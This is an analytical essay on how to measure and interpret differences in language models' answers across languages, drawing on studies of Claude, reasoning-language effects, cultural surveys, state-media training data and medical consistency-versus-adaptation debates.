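With about 15,500 conversations per language, the standard error of the difference between two averages is roughly 0.011, so even a gap of 0.03 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But a larger sample doesn't correct for systematic labelling mistakes or differences in who uses each language.

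### What the controls remove

Suppose that in both Hindi and Russian, Claude encourages the user in 60% of conversations about personal projects and 20% of those about work documents. If personal projects make up 70% of the Hindi conversations and 30% of the Russian ones, and the rest are about work documents, Claude will encourage the user in 48% of Hindi conversations and 32% of Russian ones. The 16-point gap comes entirely from what people ask about. A researcher who compares the two languages within each topic will find no gap.

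Anthropic controlled statistically for task, topic and the user's values at once. This ruled out the simplest alternative explanation for the difference in values the model expressed in Hindi conversations, which is that Hindi speakers ask for different kinds of help.

But controls account only for what the researchers recorded. Two users might both ask for feedback on a business plan, so that their conversations have the same task and topic, when one has never run a shop and the other has owned three. If beginners get warmer replies and a larger share of the Hindi speakers are beginners, Claude will look warmer in Hindi even after the controls. Anthropic lists age, profession and region among the other things that may affect the values Claude expresses. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter post by a product manager who works on multilingual software, therefore overstates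 the case when it claims that the differences "cannot be explained away" by people asking different things in different languages.

An unrecorded factor that is more common among speakers of one language can create a false gap between languages, equal to the factor's effect on the replies multiplied by the difference in how common it is. If beginners get replies that are 0.5 standard deviations warmer, the share of beginners would have to be 40 percentage points higher among Hindi speakers to produce a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. That is a large imbalance to find within one task and topic. But several smaller imbalances could add up, for example if Hindi speakers were also younger and more often asked about family businesses.

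### When a control removes too much

Users' values are harder to control for than the task. Claude often mirrors them, and Huang and colleagues found that when users expressed "authenticity", Claude tended to express it too. A study that doesn't control for users' values could mistake a difference between users for a difference in how Claude treats their languages.

Huang and colleagues recorded only the values that users stated outright, because they did not want to infer private beliefs. They found none in 54.9% of conversations. If the labels in the 2026 study were equally cautious, the control could adjust for little in many conversations. For example, Claude may respond in the same way to a founder who writes that family comes first and to one who mentions his mother in every message without saying why she matters, but only the first has stated a value.

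In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies may also influence the values a user expresses. Imagine that Hindi and Russian speakers send the same first messages, and Claude responds with encouragement in 60% of the Hindi conversations and 40% of the Russian ones. Every user who gets encouragement then writes about confidence, and nobody else does. In both languages, Claude has encouraged all the users who wrote about confidence and none of the others. A researcher who only compares users who expressed the same values would therefore miss the 20-point difference, even though it was real and Claude caused it.

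Real conversations are less clear-cut, but this control could hide part of the effect of language in the same way. Recording the user's values from the first message alone would avoid the problem, since Claude has not yet replied. But some users reveal what they care about only later.

If Hindi speakers write more warmly and Claude mirrors them, they get warmer replies, but results that fully adjust for users' warmth leave this out. It would help to publish both adjusted and unadjusted results, because the adjusted difference is a better guide to whether Claude treats similar requests differently, while the unadjusted difference describes what speakers of each language receive.

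### Claude as the judge of Claude

According to The Decoder, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels. It was one of the three models in the study, so it labelled its own conversations as well as those of two closely related models. It also labelled the users' values, so if it wrongly labels Hindi politeness as warmth, both the user and Claude could look warmer.

A labeller from the same family may also share the habits it is supposed to detect. If Claude praises weak business plans in Hindi because it has learned that such praise is normal, Sonnet may not label it. The study would then understate the difference.

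Anthropic checked the labels by manual review and by testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining language bias. The translated conversations may not reveal the most likely mistakes. A Hindi translation of an English conversation keeps whatever warmth the English had, but may lack the courtesies that Claude adds when it writes in Hindi, which a labeller might misread. Native speakers would also need to label conversations that took place in Hindi.

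In *Values in the Wild*, human reviewers judged that the values Claude extracted accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the values Claude listed were usually present, but weaker evidence that it found all of them or was equally thorough in every language.

Anthropic also points out that the axes match how people perceive the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and the company had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. As The Decoder notes, agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. This evidence is also about models rather than languages, so it can't show that the labels are comparable between Hindi and Russian.

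Outside researchers can't simply repeat the study, because the conversations are private. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside groups design studies for a tool called Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions that the researchers wrote, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. An outside group could use such a tool to ask about praise or warnings without relying on the four axes, but Claude would still be reading the conversations and answering the questions. Running a labeller from another company on the same conversations would be a stronger check of whether the languages rank in the same order.

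### Matched prompts and real conversations together

Unlike a study of real conversations, a test with matched translated prompts can keep the founder's experience, age and family identical in Hindi and Russian. But it can't show whether Hindi speakers send such plans, or what happens after the first reply.

The two designs can also seem to disagree because a survey mostly measures which side a model takes, while the four axes mostly measure how Claude helps people. The Argument, a magazine, reports that models gave mostly the same liberal, secular answers when asked the same survey questions in six languages. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because Claude could give the same opinion on divorce in Arabic and English but express it more warmly and briefly in Arabic. Pourdavood similarly found that varying the user's stated culture, rather than the language, changed how Claude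 framed its answers but not the positions it took.

To compare the designs fairly, a researcher has to score both on the same scale. She could take real first messages from Hindi and Russian speakers, with their permission, and translate each set into the other language. She would then have the model answer all four sets and measure the warmth of the replies. These results are invented:

| Average warmth (σ) | Asked in Hindi | Asked in Russian |
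|---|---:|---:|
| Requests from Hindi speakers | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Requests from Russian speakers | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Hindi speakers who write in Hindi get replies that are 0.20 standard deviations warmer than those Russian speakers get in Russian. Changing only the language accounts for 0.12 of this gap, whichever group's requests are used. The remaining 0.08 comes from what the two groups ask and how they phrase it. A researcher needs real conversations to measure the total gap, and a matched test, which sends the same requests in both languages, to measure how much of it would remain if everyone asked the same things.

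Even if the translations are sound, the language effect may differ between the two rows. If it were 0.20 for the Hindi speakers' requests and zero for the Russian speakers', Claude would be warmer in Hindi only for certain kinds of request, and she could look for what those requests have in common.

Records of real use also show how much weight to give each kind of request. Suppose a matched test finds that Claude encourages people more often in Hindi, by 10 percentage points when they ask about personal projects and by 2 when they ask about emails. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average gap is 6 points. But if 30% of real requests concern personal projects and 70% concern emails, the average gap in real use is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

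Long conversations are the hardest to match across languages. The Hindi and Russian conversations diverge after the first reply, so a follow-up message that makes sense in one may not fit the other. A researcher can have another model play the founder, but that model may also behave differently in Hindi. Records of real use are still more direct evidence of differences that build up over an hour of conversation, though they can't fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the person using it.

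## Tracing a difference to its source

A developer finds that her model encourages 60% of the founders who ask about their business plans in Hindi, but only 40% of those who send the same plans in Russian. She has checked the translations, the noise and the scoring, so the gap is real. She still can't tell how to fix it, because it could come from several sources:

| Possible source | How it could produce the gap | Likely repair |
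|---|---|---|
| Training text | Hindi text about small businesses is more optimistic | Change the mix of Hindi text |
| Reasoning language | The model is more lenient when it works out its answer in Hindi | Change the reasoning language, or make the model stricter in Hindi |
| A guess about the user | The model assumes that a Hindi speaker lives in India, where the shop would cost less | Ask where the user lives, or use what he has already said |
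| Weak fine-tuning | The model has seen few examples of careful business advice in Hindi | Add such examples |

The source also affects whether the gap is a fault. Guessing that the user lives in India may be sensible if he hasn't given a location. But if the model learned its optimism from franchise advertisements, the gap would be hard to defend wherever he lives.

A comparison of Hindi with Russian can't separate these sources, because they can all change with the language. A researcher has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

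### Input language and reasoning language

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in a language other than the user's. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tested five open models. They reasoned mostly in English whatever language the question was in, but tended to answer in the question's language. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one Qwen3 model never reasoned in Arabic when asked in Arabic.

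Li and colleagues separated the two languages by telling models which one to reason in. With English and Chinese, this gives four conditions. They used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The table shows how often Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, blamed the writer:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|
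| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test would compare only the all-English condition with the all-Chinese one and find a drop of 24 points. The other two conditions show where the drop comes from. The effect of input language is the change from the first row to the second:

- reasoning in English: 57.4 − 54.9 = 2.5
- reasoning in Chinese: 30.9 − 33.7 = −2.8
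- average: −0.15

The effect of reasoning language is the change from the first column to the second:

- story in English: 33.7 − 54.9 = −21.2
- story in Chinese: 30.9 − 57.4 = −26.5
- average: −23.85

The two averages add up to the full 24-point drop. Nearly all of the drop is associated with the reasoning language, so translating the stories better would barely change it.

The interaction measures how much the effect of the input language depends on the reasoning language. If it were zero, the input language would have the same effect whichever language Ernie reasoned in. Here it is −2.8 − 2.5 = −5.3 points. A Chinese story made Ernie slightly harsher when it reasoned in English and slightly milder when it reasoned in Chinese.

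A large interaction between input language and reasoning language can completely hide a problem. For example, a model might blame the writer in 35% of stories when the two languages match and in 50% when they differ. An ordinary test with matched languages would find no gap, but if the model switches to English reasoning for Chinese stories, its Chinese users will get harsher verdicts. The average effect of each language would also be zero, because changes of +15 and −15 points cancel out. Li and colleagues therefore average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, and get 2.65 points for Ernie's input language and 23.85 for its reasoning language.

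### Moral judgements in English and Chinese

Li and colleagues tested nine models in all four conditions, using the Reddit stories and 1,048 others adapted from a Chinese test of moral judgement. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of blamed writers by an average of 7.16 points, and changing the input language shifted it by 3.46. On the Chinese stories, the shifts were 6.88 and 3.34 points.

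The ratio of about two is less certain than it looks from these figures. Averaging the verdict rates listed for each model gives effects of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones, or ratios of 1.6 and 3. Each condition was also run only once, and the averages ignore the direction of each shift, so even random shifts count as positive. If a fifth of 800 verdicts flipped at random, the verdict rate would typically move by about 1.3 points. Still, reasoning language has the larger average effect in every version of the calculation, including a repeat with eight models and Chinese stories produced by Google Translate.

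When Li and colleagues counted individual verdicts that flipped, the two languages mattered about equally on the Reddit stories, and input language often mattered more on the Chinese ones. Reasoning language can still have twice the effect on the overall share if the flips caused by input language go in both directions and partly cancel out. Suppose that changing the input language of 100 stories makes 10 verdicts harsher and 10 milder, while changing the reasoning language makes 4 harsher and 16 milder. Each change flips 20 verdicts, but only the second moves the overall share, by 12 points.

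The study also reports that four of the nine models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS 20B, Grok 4 and GLM 4.6), or 44%, depend on context in a way that ordinary tests miss. On the Reddit stories, changing either language flipped a similar number of these models' verdicts, but on the Chinese stories, changing the input language flipped clearly more. A test with matched languages can't detect this, and neither can a test with only one set of stories. However, three of the four models were already close to the study's arbitrary cutoff on the Reddit stories. With so few models, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The two sets of stories also differ in topic and style, so culture may not be the reason for the change.

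Even the larger effect of reasoning language has more than one possible explanation. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which also gives the model an identity. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with milder verdicts. Some models often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. The instruction also controls only the model's written reasoning, which may not match the computation that produces its verdict.

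The models' moral priorities changed little, which may be the most useful result for a developer. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness affected each model's verdicts, and found a similar order in all conditions (average rank correlation 0.88). The models mostly applied the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, and adjusting how strict a model is should be easier than retraining its priorities.

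Making a model always reason in English could make some of its answers worse. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites research in which reasoning in the user's language lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks but improved it on questions about local culture. Reasoning in English may therefore help when the founder asks about profit margins, but it may be worse when he asks how to approach his father-in-law for a loan.

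### Holding the user's identity fixed

In one of the Reddit stories, a woman asks whether she was wrong to object when her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying with her, showered together. A model blamed her in English but took her side in Chinese. Its Chinese answer explained that shared bathing can cause awkwardness "in Chinese family culture", although she had not given her nationality.

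The model may have guessed it from the language, but the translation could also have suggested it. Li and colleagues had asked for cultural details to be adapted where appropriate, and in another story YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. A researcher can test for such guesses by stating who the user is and then changing only the language.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, by Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, gives a formal definition for this test. Let M(u, x, l) be a model's answer to a user with identity u who asks question x in language l. The model shows cross-lingual cultural inconsistency if, for any two languages l₁ and l₂,

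M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂)

where ≠ means that the answers differ in substance and not just in wording. For example, a British user who asks about literature might hear about Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

A single pair of answers could meet this definition by chance, so Resck and colleagues measured agreement across eight languages on 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They used a version of Fleiss' kappa that treats each unusable answer as different from every other answer, so garbled replies in Persian can't make a model look more consistent.

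They asked the questions first without an identity and then with each of eight nationalities, using instructions such as "You are a person from Mexico". The last two columns are averages over the nationalities:

| Model | Agreement, no identity | Agreement, identity stated | Answers that fit the stated country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 50% |
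| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 58% |

The last column is necessary because a model that gives a Mexican user American answers in every language is consistent but still wrong about her.

Stating the asker's identity raised agreement between languages by at most 0.04, which is close to the uncertainty in the scores. It should have removed most of the variation if the models had varied their answers only because they didn't know who was asking. Either the language overrode the stated identity, or much of the variation had another source. The models' weaker command of some languages may be one such source, since agreement was higher among English, Chinese and Spanish than among the other five languages.

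Some evidence from inside the models suggests that the language overrode the identity. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and Resck and colleagues read off a provisional answer after each one. In Llama's later layers, answers typical of the country associated with the language became more common, at about the point where the provisional answers settled. For seven of the eight countries, the increase was steepest in that country's own language. These are only observations. To show that these layers cause the final answer to change, a researcher would have to alter their activations and check whether the answer changed.

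Users seldom state their nationality. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) therefore uses conversations with six levels of information, from no clue at all to an explicit statement. A user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, and later ask a question whose answer should be 40 °C for a French person and 104 °F for an American. The models could infer the user's background but failed to apply it, so teaching them to infer it better would not fix the problem.

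### Language compared with explicit instruction

Fixed-identity tests show whether language changes a model's answers when the prompt identifies the user. A related question is whether writing in Hindi changes them in the same way as asking for an Indian point of view.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 survey questions about values to 10 models in 11 languages, pairing each language with one country, such as Hindi with India and Dutch with the Netherlands. They compared three main kinds of prompt. One used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Another used English and asked for a national perspective, such as that of an Indian person. The third asked for the same national perspective in the local language. A fourth variant named no perspective. They ran every prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 responses in total.

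Changing only the language made the models' answers vary about as much as naming a culture in an English prompt did. On questions from the World Values Survey, the standard deviation across countries averaged 16% of the mean when only the language changed, 18% when only the named culture changed, and 21% among people in those countries. The models gave their most common answer 87% of the time when the same prompt was repeated, so they were fairly consistent within each condition.

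But naming the culture brought the answers closer to those of real people than changing the language did. Part of the questionnaire scores countries on dimensions such as individualism. This table shows the average correlation between the models' scores and the human scores for two of them:

| What changed | Individualism | Indulgence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language only | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Language and named culture | 0.59 | 0.35 |
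| Named culture only, in English | 0.78 | 0.66 |

A model's answers can therefore change with the language without moving closer to the values of the people who speak it, which is a strong reason not to assume that differences between languages are adaptation. Using the local language as well as naming the culture did not improve the fit overall, and worsened it for these two dimensions.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap for cultural knowledge when it compared English questions that stated the cultural context with local-language questions that did not. The gap was larger in smaller models, but adding one culturally specific word to the prompt could be enough to produce a local answer. If adding such a word produces the missing answer, the model already has the knowledge, and training it on more text about that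 country may be the wrong fix.

Whatever the language or the named culture, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. For example, people in different countries disagree widely about whether homosexuality is justifiable, but the models rated it as highly justifiable in most conditions. This was true of Chinese models as well as American and European ones.

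Explicit instructions can also produce caricatures. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini's answer was leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. When asked to answer as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade".

Some of the effect of language in this study may come from translation. One survey question is about "having casual sex" in English, sex with frequently changing partners in German, and sex outside marriage in Arabic. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran their tests in late 2024 and April 2025. Newer models may follow cultural instructions better, so the contrast between language and instruction is worth testing again.

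### State media and answers about China

None of these designs shows what in the training text makes a model answer differently. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in *Nature*, investigated one possible answer: governments that control the news also shape the text from which models learn the country's language. They concentrated on articles that Chinese newspapers published from government scripts, and on news from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that promotes official ideology. The paper combines six studies, and only some of them are experiments:

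| Study | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public training text | Nothing | 1.64% of Chinese documents closely matched state-coordinated news |
| 2. Memorised phrases | Nothing | Commercial models completed 3% to almost 10% of distinctive state phrases |
| 3. Extra training | The training text | State-scripted news made a model's answers more favourable to China's government |
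| 4. Written questions | The prompt language | Answers about China were more favourable in Chinese |
| 5. Real users' questions | The prompt language | The same pattern as in study 4 |
| 6. 37 countries | The prompt language, but not press freedom | Local-language answers favoured the government more where the press was less free |

Studies 1 and 2 show that the material is available to developers and that commercial models have probably learned from it. The match rate reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them. But finding a text in the training data doesn't show that it changed any answers.

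In study 4, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated each pair into a single language so that the assistants couldn't tell which answer was originally Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants picked the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. Only the prompt language differed, so this is good evidence that language caused the difference. The comparison can't show that state media caused it, because Chinese text written without state influence might also be more favourable to China than English text is.

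Only Study 3 changed what a model learned. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained separate copies further, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave every copy the same fine-tuning in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so.

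When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democratic country, but after training on the same amount of ordinary web text instead, it still described China as autocratic. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer written characters with Chinese, which fits the pattern in the commercial models.

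The experiment is causal evidence that state media text can shift a model's answers. Because the versions had the same fine-tuning, weak fine-tuning can't explain the difference between them. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media. The articles came at the end of Llama's training, when new text tends to have more influence, and that training included little other Chinese text to balance them.

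Study 6 extends the pattern beyond China to countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, so that one government's media could plausibly dominate the text. Messing, one of the paper's authors, later repeated the analysis with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much the local-language answers favoured the government. A chart for GPT-5.5 in the research team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, shows the same trend.

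That correlation is strong, but countries with a controlled press may also differ from others in wealth, in how much text they put online, or in how their citizens write about politics. Waight and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that some languages produce more positive answers about any government. They asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. This makes state media a more likely explanation but doesn't rule out the other differences between countries.

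One advantage of testing American models is that Chinese regulators don't control them directly. For models made in China, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that training data and companies' compliance with regulation are competing explanations, and that the state influences both. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes the same difficulty more generally. A developer's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its rules for moderating answers, so comparing a Chinese model in Chinese with an American one in English changes all of these at once.

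### Why outsiders can rarely test the training data

The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the state-scripted articles and once without them, changing nothing else. Outside researchers can almost never do this with a commercial model, because they don't know what text it was trained on and training a large model from scratch is too expensive. They also can't easily remove the influence of particular documents from a trained model without damaging it.

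Each substitute leaves a gap. Searching public collections such as the one in study 1 shows what developers could have used. Testing for memorised phrases shows what was probably in a model's training data, but only for phrases that appeared often. Adding text to an open model shows what effect the text can have, but not what effect it had in a different model trained differently. Waight and colleagues argue that no single study settles the question but that state influence is the best explanation for all six together. It is reasonable to conclude from this that the effect exists, but its size in commercial models remains unknown.

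A developer is in a better position because she can train two small models on her own data, one with the suspect documents and one without, and fine-tune both in the same way. To test for weak fine-tuning, she could give two copies of one pretrained model different fine-tuning examples, as Yoon and colleagues did with safety training. She could also look for internal signs that a model recognises a problem but doesn't act on it, as Aziz and colleagues did for refusals. Small models may not behave exactly as a large one would, but testing them can show which repair to try first.

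Without such tests, a developer may remove the gap but leave its source in place. Waight and colleagues note that a company could eliminate the difference between Chinese and English answers by secretly translating every question, or by extensive fine-tuning, while state media continued to influence the model. The gap can also be small because a model favours the same side in both languages. In Messing's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both.

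## Deciding which measured differences are acceptable

A developer who finds a real difference between her model's Hindi and Russian answers and traces it to its source still has to decide whether to remove it. People who hold the consistency position would tell her to remove it, because truth, safety and fair treatment do not depend on language. People who hold the adaptation position would warn her that this may make the model worse, because a correct or helpful answer can depend on local guidelines, institutions and norms. Bui and colleagues describe this disagreement in medicine, but it arises for almost any subject on which people ask for advice.

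### The case for each position

Some of the best evidence that models should behave consistently across languages concerns mental health. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese than in English and rated depression as less severe. A severely depressed person needs help in either language, whatever the local attitudes to mental illness. The difference is also unfair to people who speak only Chinese, because they can't ask again in English as bilingual speakers can, and have no way of knowing that a better answer exists.

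Supporters of consistency can also argue that calling a difference "adaptation" makes it easy to excuse poor service. If a model performs poorly on medical questions in Swahili and its answers refer people to their elders, this may be mistaken for cultural sensitivity. Bui and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their findings to justify harmful medical answers in this way.

One argument for adaptation is that national guidelines differ even when doctors rely on the same research. To find osteoporosis patients who are likely to break a bone, the American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables. Doctors in German-speaking countries use a calculator with about 50 variables besides bone density, gender and age. A patient in Munich who is given the American calculation gets accurate information, but her doctor will use a different calculator.

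People also need advice they can act on. Bui and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 80% of Africa's population relies on traditional herbal medicine for primary care, while medical models default to Western treatments. If a reply never mentions herbs, a patient who takes one won't learn from it that the herb interacts with a prescribed drug.

A developer who wants the same answer everywhere usually ends up with an American one. In the Indian study of women's health advice, locally appropriate guidance on breastfeeding failed the scoring rules because it left out US federal law.

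### Four test cases

Metformin, a common diabetes drug, works mainly by reducing the amount of glucose the liver releases. If a model describes a different mechanism in Hindi, it has made a mistake. A supporter of adaptation can agree and still want the Hindi explanation to use familiar comparisons and the brand names used in local pharmacies.

Cancer screening schedules depend on the country. A 47-year-old in the United States is already due for bowel cancer screening, but one in a country that starts at 50 is not. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did not reliably give the recommendations for the right country. The schedule does not change with language, so a Russian speaker in Chicago needs the American one. When the country is clear, both positions lead to the same answer. They differ only on what the model should do when language is its only clue to the country.

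Suppose the founder's father wants him to close the herbal remedy shop and return to a salaried job, and he asks the model whether he should obey. It seems unfair to give two sons in the same situation different advice because one of them wrote in Hindi. But their situations may differ. One son might lose his home by refusing, while the other would only face an awkward dinner. Good advice takes such differences into account, but the language a son writes in is weak evidence of what his father will do. In either language, the model could set out the same considerations and ask what would happen if the son refused.

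The case for adapting replies to each language is strongest for the tone of criticism. A remark that sounds mild in Russian may sound insulting in a word-for-word Hindi translation, so a model may need different words to give the Russian-speaking and Hindi-speaking founders the same idea of how serious a problem is. A developer can test whether this works by showing each reply to native speakers and asking them to list the plan's main problems and estimate its chances of success. If the Hindi readers miss a problem that the Russian readers notice, the softer tone has changed the content of the advice.

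### What 348 professionals preferred

Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people who worked in medicine, language technology or anthropology and who were citizens of Germany, Spain or the United States or worked there. The question described an AI system that answers identical medical questions differently depending on the language. Participants could choose one of two opinions:

1. The language should not influence the answer, which should rest exclusively on current scientific knowledge.
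2. The answer should follow the medical practices of the culture to which the language belongs.

The researchers also put the question to 11 open models, instructing them to answer as a member of each profession in each country. The human percentages below are averages across the three countries:

| Profession | People surveyed | People who chose consistency | Models in that role that chose consistency, asked in English |
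|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 170 | 54% | 84% |
| Language technology | 121 | 61% | 80% |
| Anthropology | 57 | 19% | 16% |

In every country, at least 75% of the anthropologists favoured adaptation. Bui and colleagues point out that anthropologists learn to treat cultural variation as normal and to distrust universal claims.

Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred consistency. Only the German result differed significantly from an even split. The gap between Germany and the United States was barely significant, and would be borderline after correcting for comparisons between three pairs of countries. Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors are more aware of cultural differences. They found that ranking the countries by the share of medical articles that deal with culture gives the same order, though two unrelated rankings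 of three countries would match one time in six.

They conclude that there is no consensus among people in medicine or language technology. That is fair, but it partly reflects the small size of the groups. Only 21 of the language technology participants were in Spain, so at least 16 would have had to agree for the result to be significant. Across all three countries, roughly 60% of the 121 language technology participants supported consistency. If the profession were evenly split, a sample this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. People in language technology therefore probably lean towards consistency, though a large minority disagrees.

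The models' answers closely matched those of the anthropologists but greatly overstated support for consistency in the other two professions. They also did not reproduce the differences between countries. When the researchers asked in English for the view of an American medical professional, the models chose consistency more than 90% of the time, while only 43% of actual American medical professionals did.

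The models' answers about whether language should matter also depended on the language used. In the medical role, they chose consistency 84% of the time in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German. With no assigned role, Aya Expanse 32B chose adaptation in all 20 runs in English and all 20 in German, but consistency in all 20 in Spanish. Developers who want doctors' views will therefore need to ask doctors rather than rely on a model's answers in the medical role.

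### What the survey could not capture

Each of the two options combines opinions that people can hold separately. Someone who wants every patient to get the guidelines of the country they live in, whatever language they use, would have to choose between an option that mentions only scientific knowledge and one that ties medical practice to language. The options also don't distinguish what a reply contains from how the model phrases it.

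Participants could write in another answer, which the researchers assigned to one of the two positions where possible, and they could add comments. The most common main theme in the 44 relevant comments was that the content should stay the same while the communication adapts (13 comments). Other themes included that illness is culturally situated (eight), that language is not the same as culture (eight), and that adaptation risks harmful bias (seven).

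The sample also has limits. All three countries are rich and Western. Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation where traditional medicine plays a larger role, but they haven't tested this. They recruited partly through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. They tested those participants' knowledge of language technology by asking them to complete the title of a famous paper, "Attention is all you need", which is easy to look up. Only three of the 47 American participants in this group reported a PhD as their highest degree, so the group probably extends beyond researchers who design multilingual models.

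The survey also didn't ask patients, and professionals' opinions can't establish which policy helps patients. Bui and colleagues say no study has tested this. A researcher could randomly assign patients to a model that gives the same answers worldwide or one that uses local guidelines, then compare how many in each group book the right test at the right time.

### Does the subject decide?

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) proposes that whether a difference is acceptable depends on the subject of the question. The paper distinguishes questions with checkable answers from moral questions whose answers depend on society and culture. It describes consistency across languages as desirable for the first kind, while differences on the second kind might reflect the values of the people who speak each language.

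Researchers asked GPT-4o mini to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable each of 13 actions is. The actions came from two international surveys and included divorce, political violence and cheating on taxes. The researchers asked ten times in each of the surveys' languages and compared the model's average ratings with those of people in each country.

The model's answers varied with the language, but they did not adapt to the differences between populations. People in different countries disagree widely about homosexuality, abortion and divorce, but the model's answers on these subjects were much more alike and clustered around values typical of rich Western countries. People nearly everywhere disapprove of political violence, yet the model's ratings of it varied more between countries than people's ratings did.

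The study covers one small, older model, and the result on political violence comes from a single question. On some subjects, the paper also contradicts itself about whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people outside the West. Still, it shows why a developer can't approve a difference just because it concerns morality. Even if she thinks it's acceptable for answers about divorce to vary by culture, she has to check that her model's answers vary in the right way.

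Used as a general rule, the proposal also puts some questions in the wrong group. Screening schedules vary by country, even though anyone can check them. Few people would want a model to defend slavery in some languages, though nobody can look up whether slavery is wrong. A better test is what makes an answer right. An explanation of how metformin works is right because of the drug's chemistry, which is the same everywhere. A screening schedule is right because a health service has decided on it, so the right schedule can differ between health services.

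Many requests need an answer that is partly the same everywhere and partly adapted to the user's circumstances. Suppose a woman asks whether she can stop taking metformin and drink a herbal tea instead, as her mother advises. The warning that the tea is no substitute for her medicine should be the same in every language. The advice on where to get her blood sugar tested should fit where she lives, and the advice on how to raise the subject with her mother should fit her family. A reviewer can judge these parts separately. If the whole reply gets a single score, good local advice could offset a missing warning.

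Medical facts can't always be neatly separated from local choices. The osteoporosis guidelines, for example, reflect costs and preferences as well as evidence. Bui and colleagues also point out that no test separates the medical questions on which answers should agree from those on which they may differ.

### When the user has already said where she lives

A model should give more weight to what a user says about her circumstances than to what it guesses from her language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* treats ignoring a stated identity as a failure to follow instructions, but accepts that adaptation is often desirable for questions about a particular place. Both positions can support this rule, since a consistent model would give a resident of Riga the same Latvian information in any language. Tests that keep the user's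 identity fixed while changing the language show that models often break the rule.

The rule has a limit, because nationality is also only a clue. A person who mentions she is Mexican has not asked for the opinions of an average Mexican. The model can reasonably use Mexican law when she asks about a contract, but it should not assume she is Catholic when she asks about divorce.

If the user has given no location, the model has to guess, ask or cover several possibilities. Suppose 70% of the people who ask in Russian about cancer screening live in Russia. A model that always assumes the user lives there will give the wrong schedule to the other 30%, who may not notice. Asking for the country requires one short extra message from everyone, which is worthwhile for cancer screening. In an emergency there is no time to ask, so it is better to give the most likely emergency number at once and add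 the alternative.

### Questions to ask of a measured difference

These considerations suggest five questions for a developer who is deciding what to do about a difference:

1. Does it exceed the noise baseline? If not, there is no difference between the languages to judge, although noisy answers may need fixing for their own sake.
2. Does it concern content or manner? A difference in content needs a specific justification. A difference in manner needs one only if it changes what readers learn or decide.
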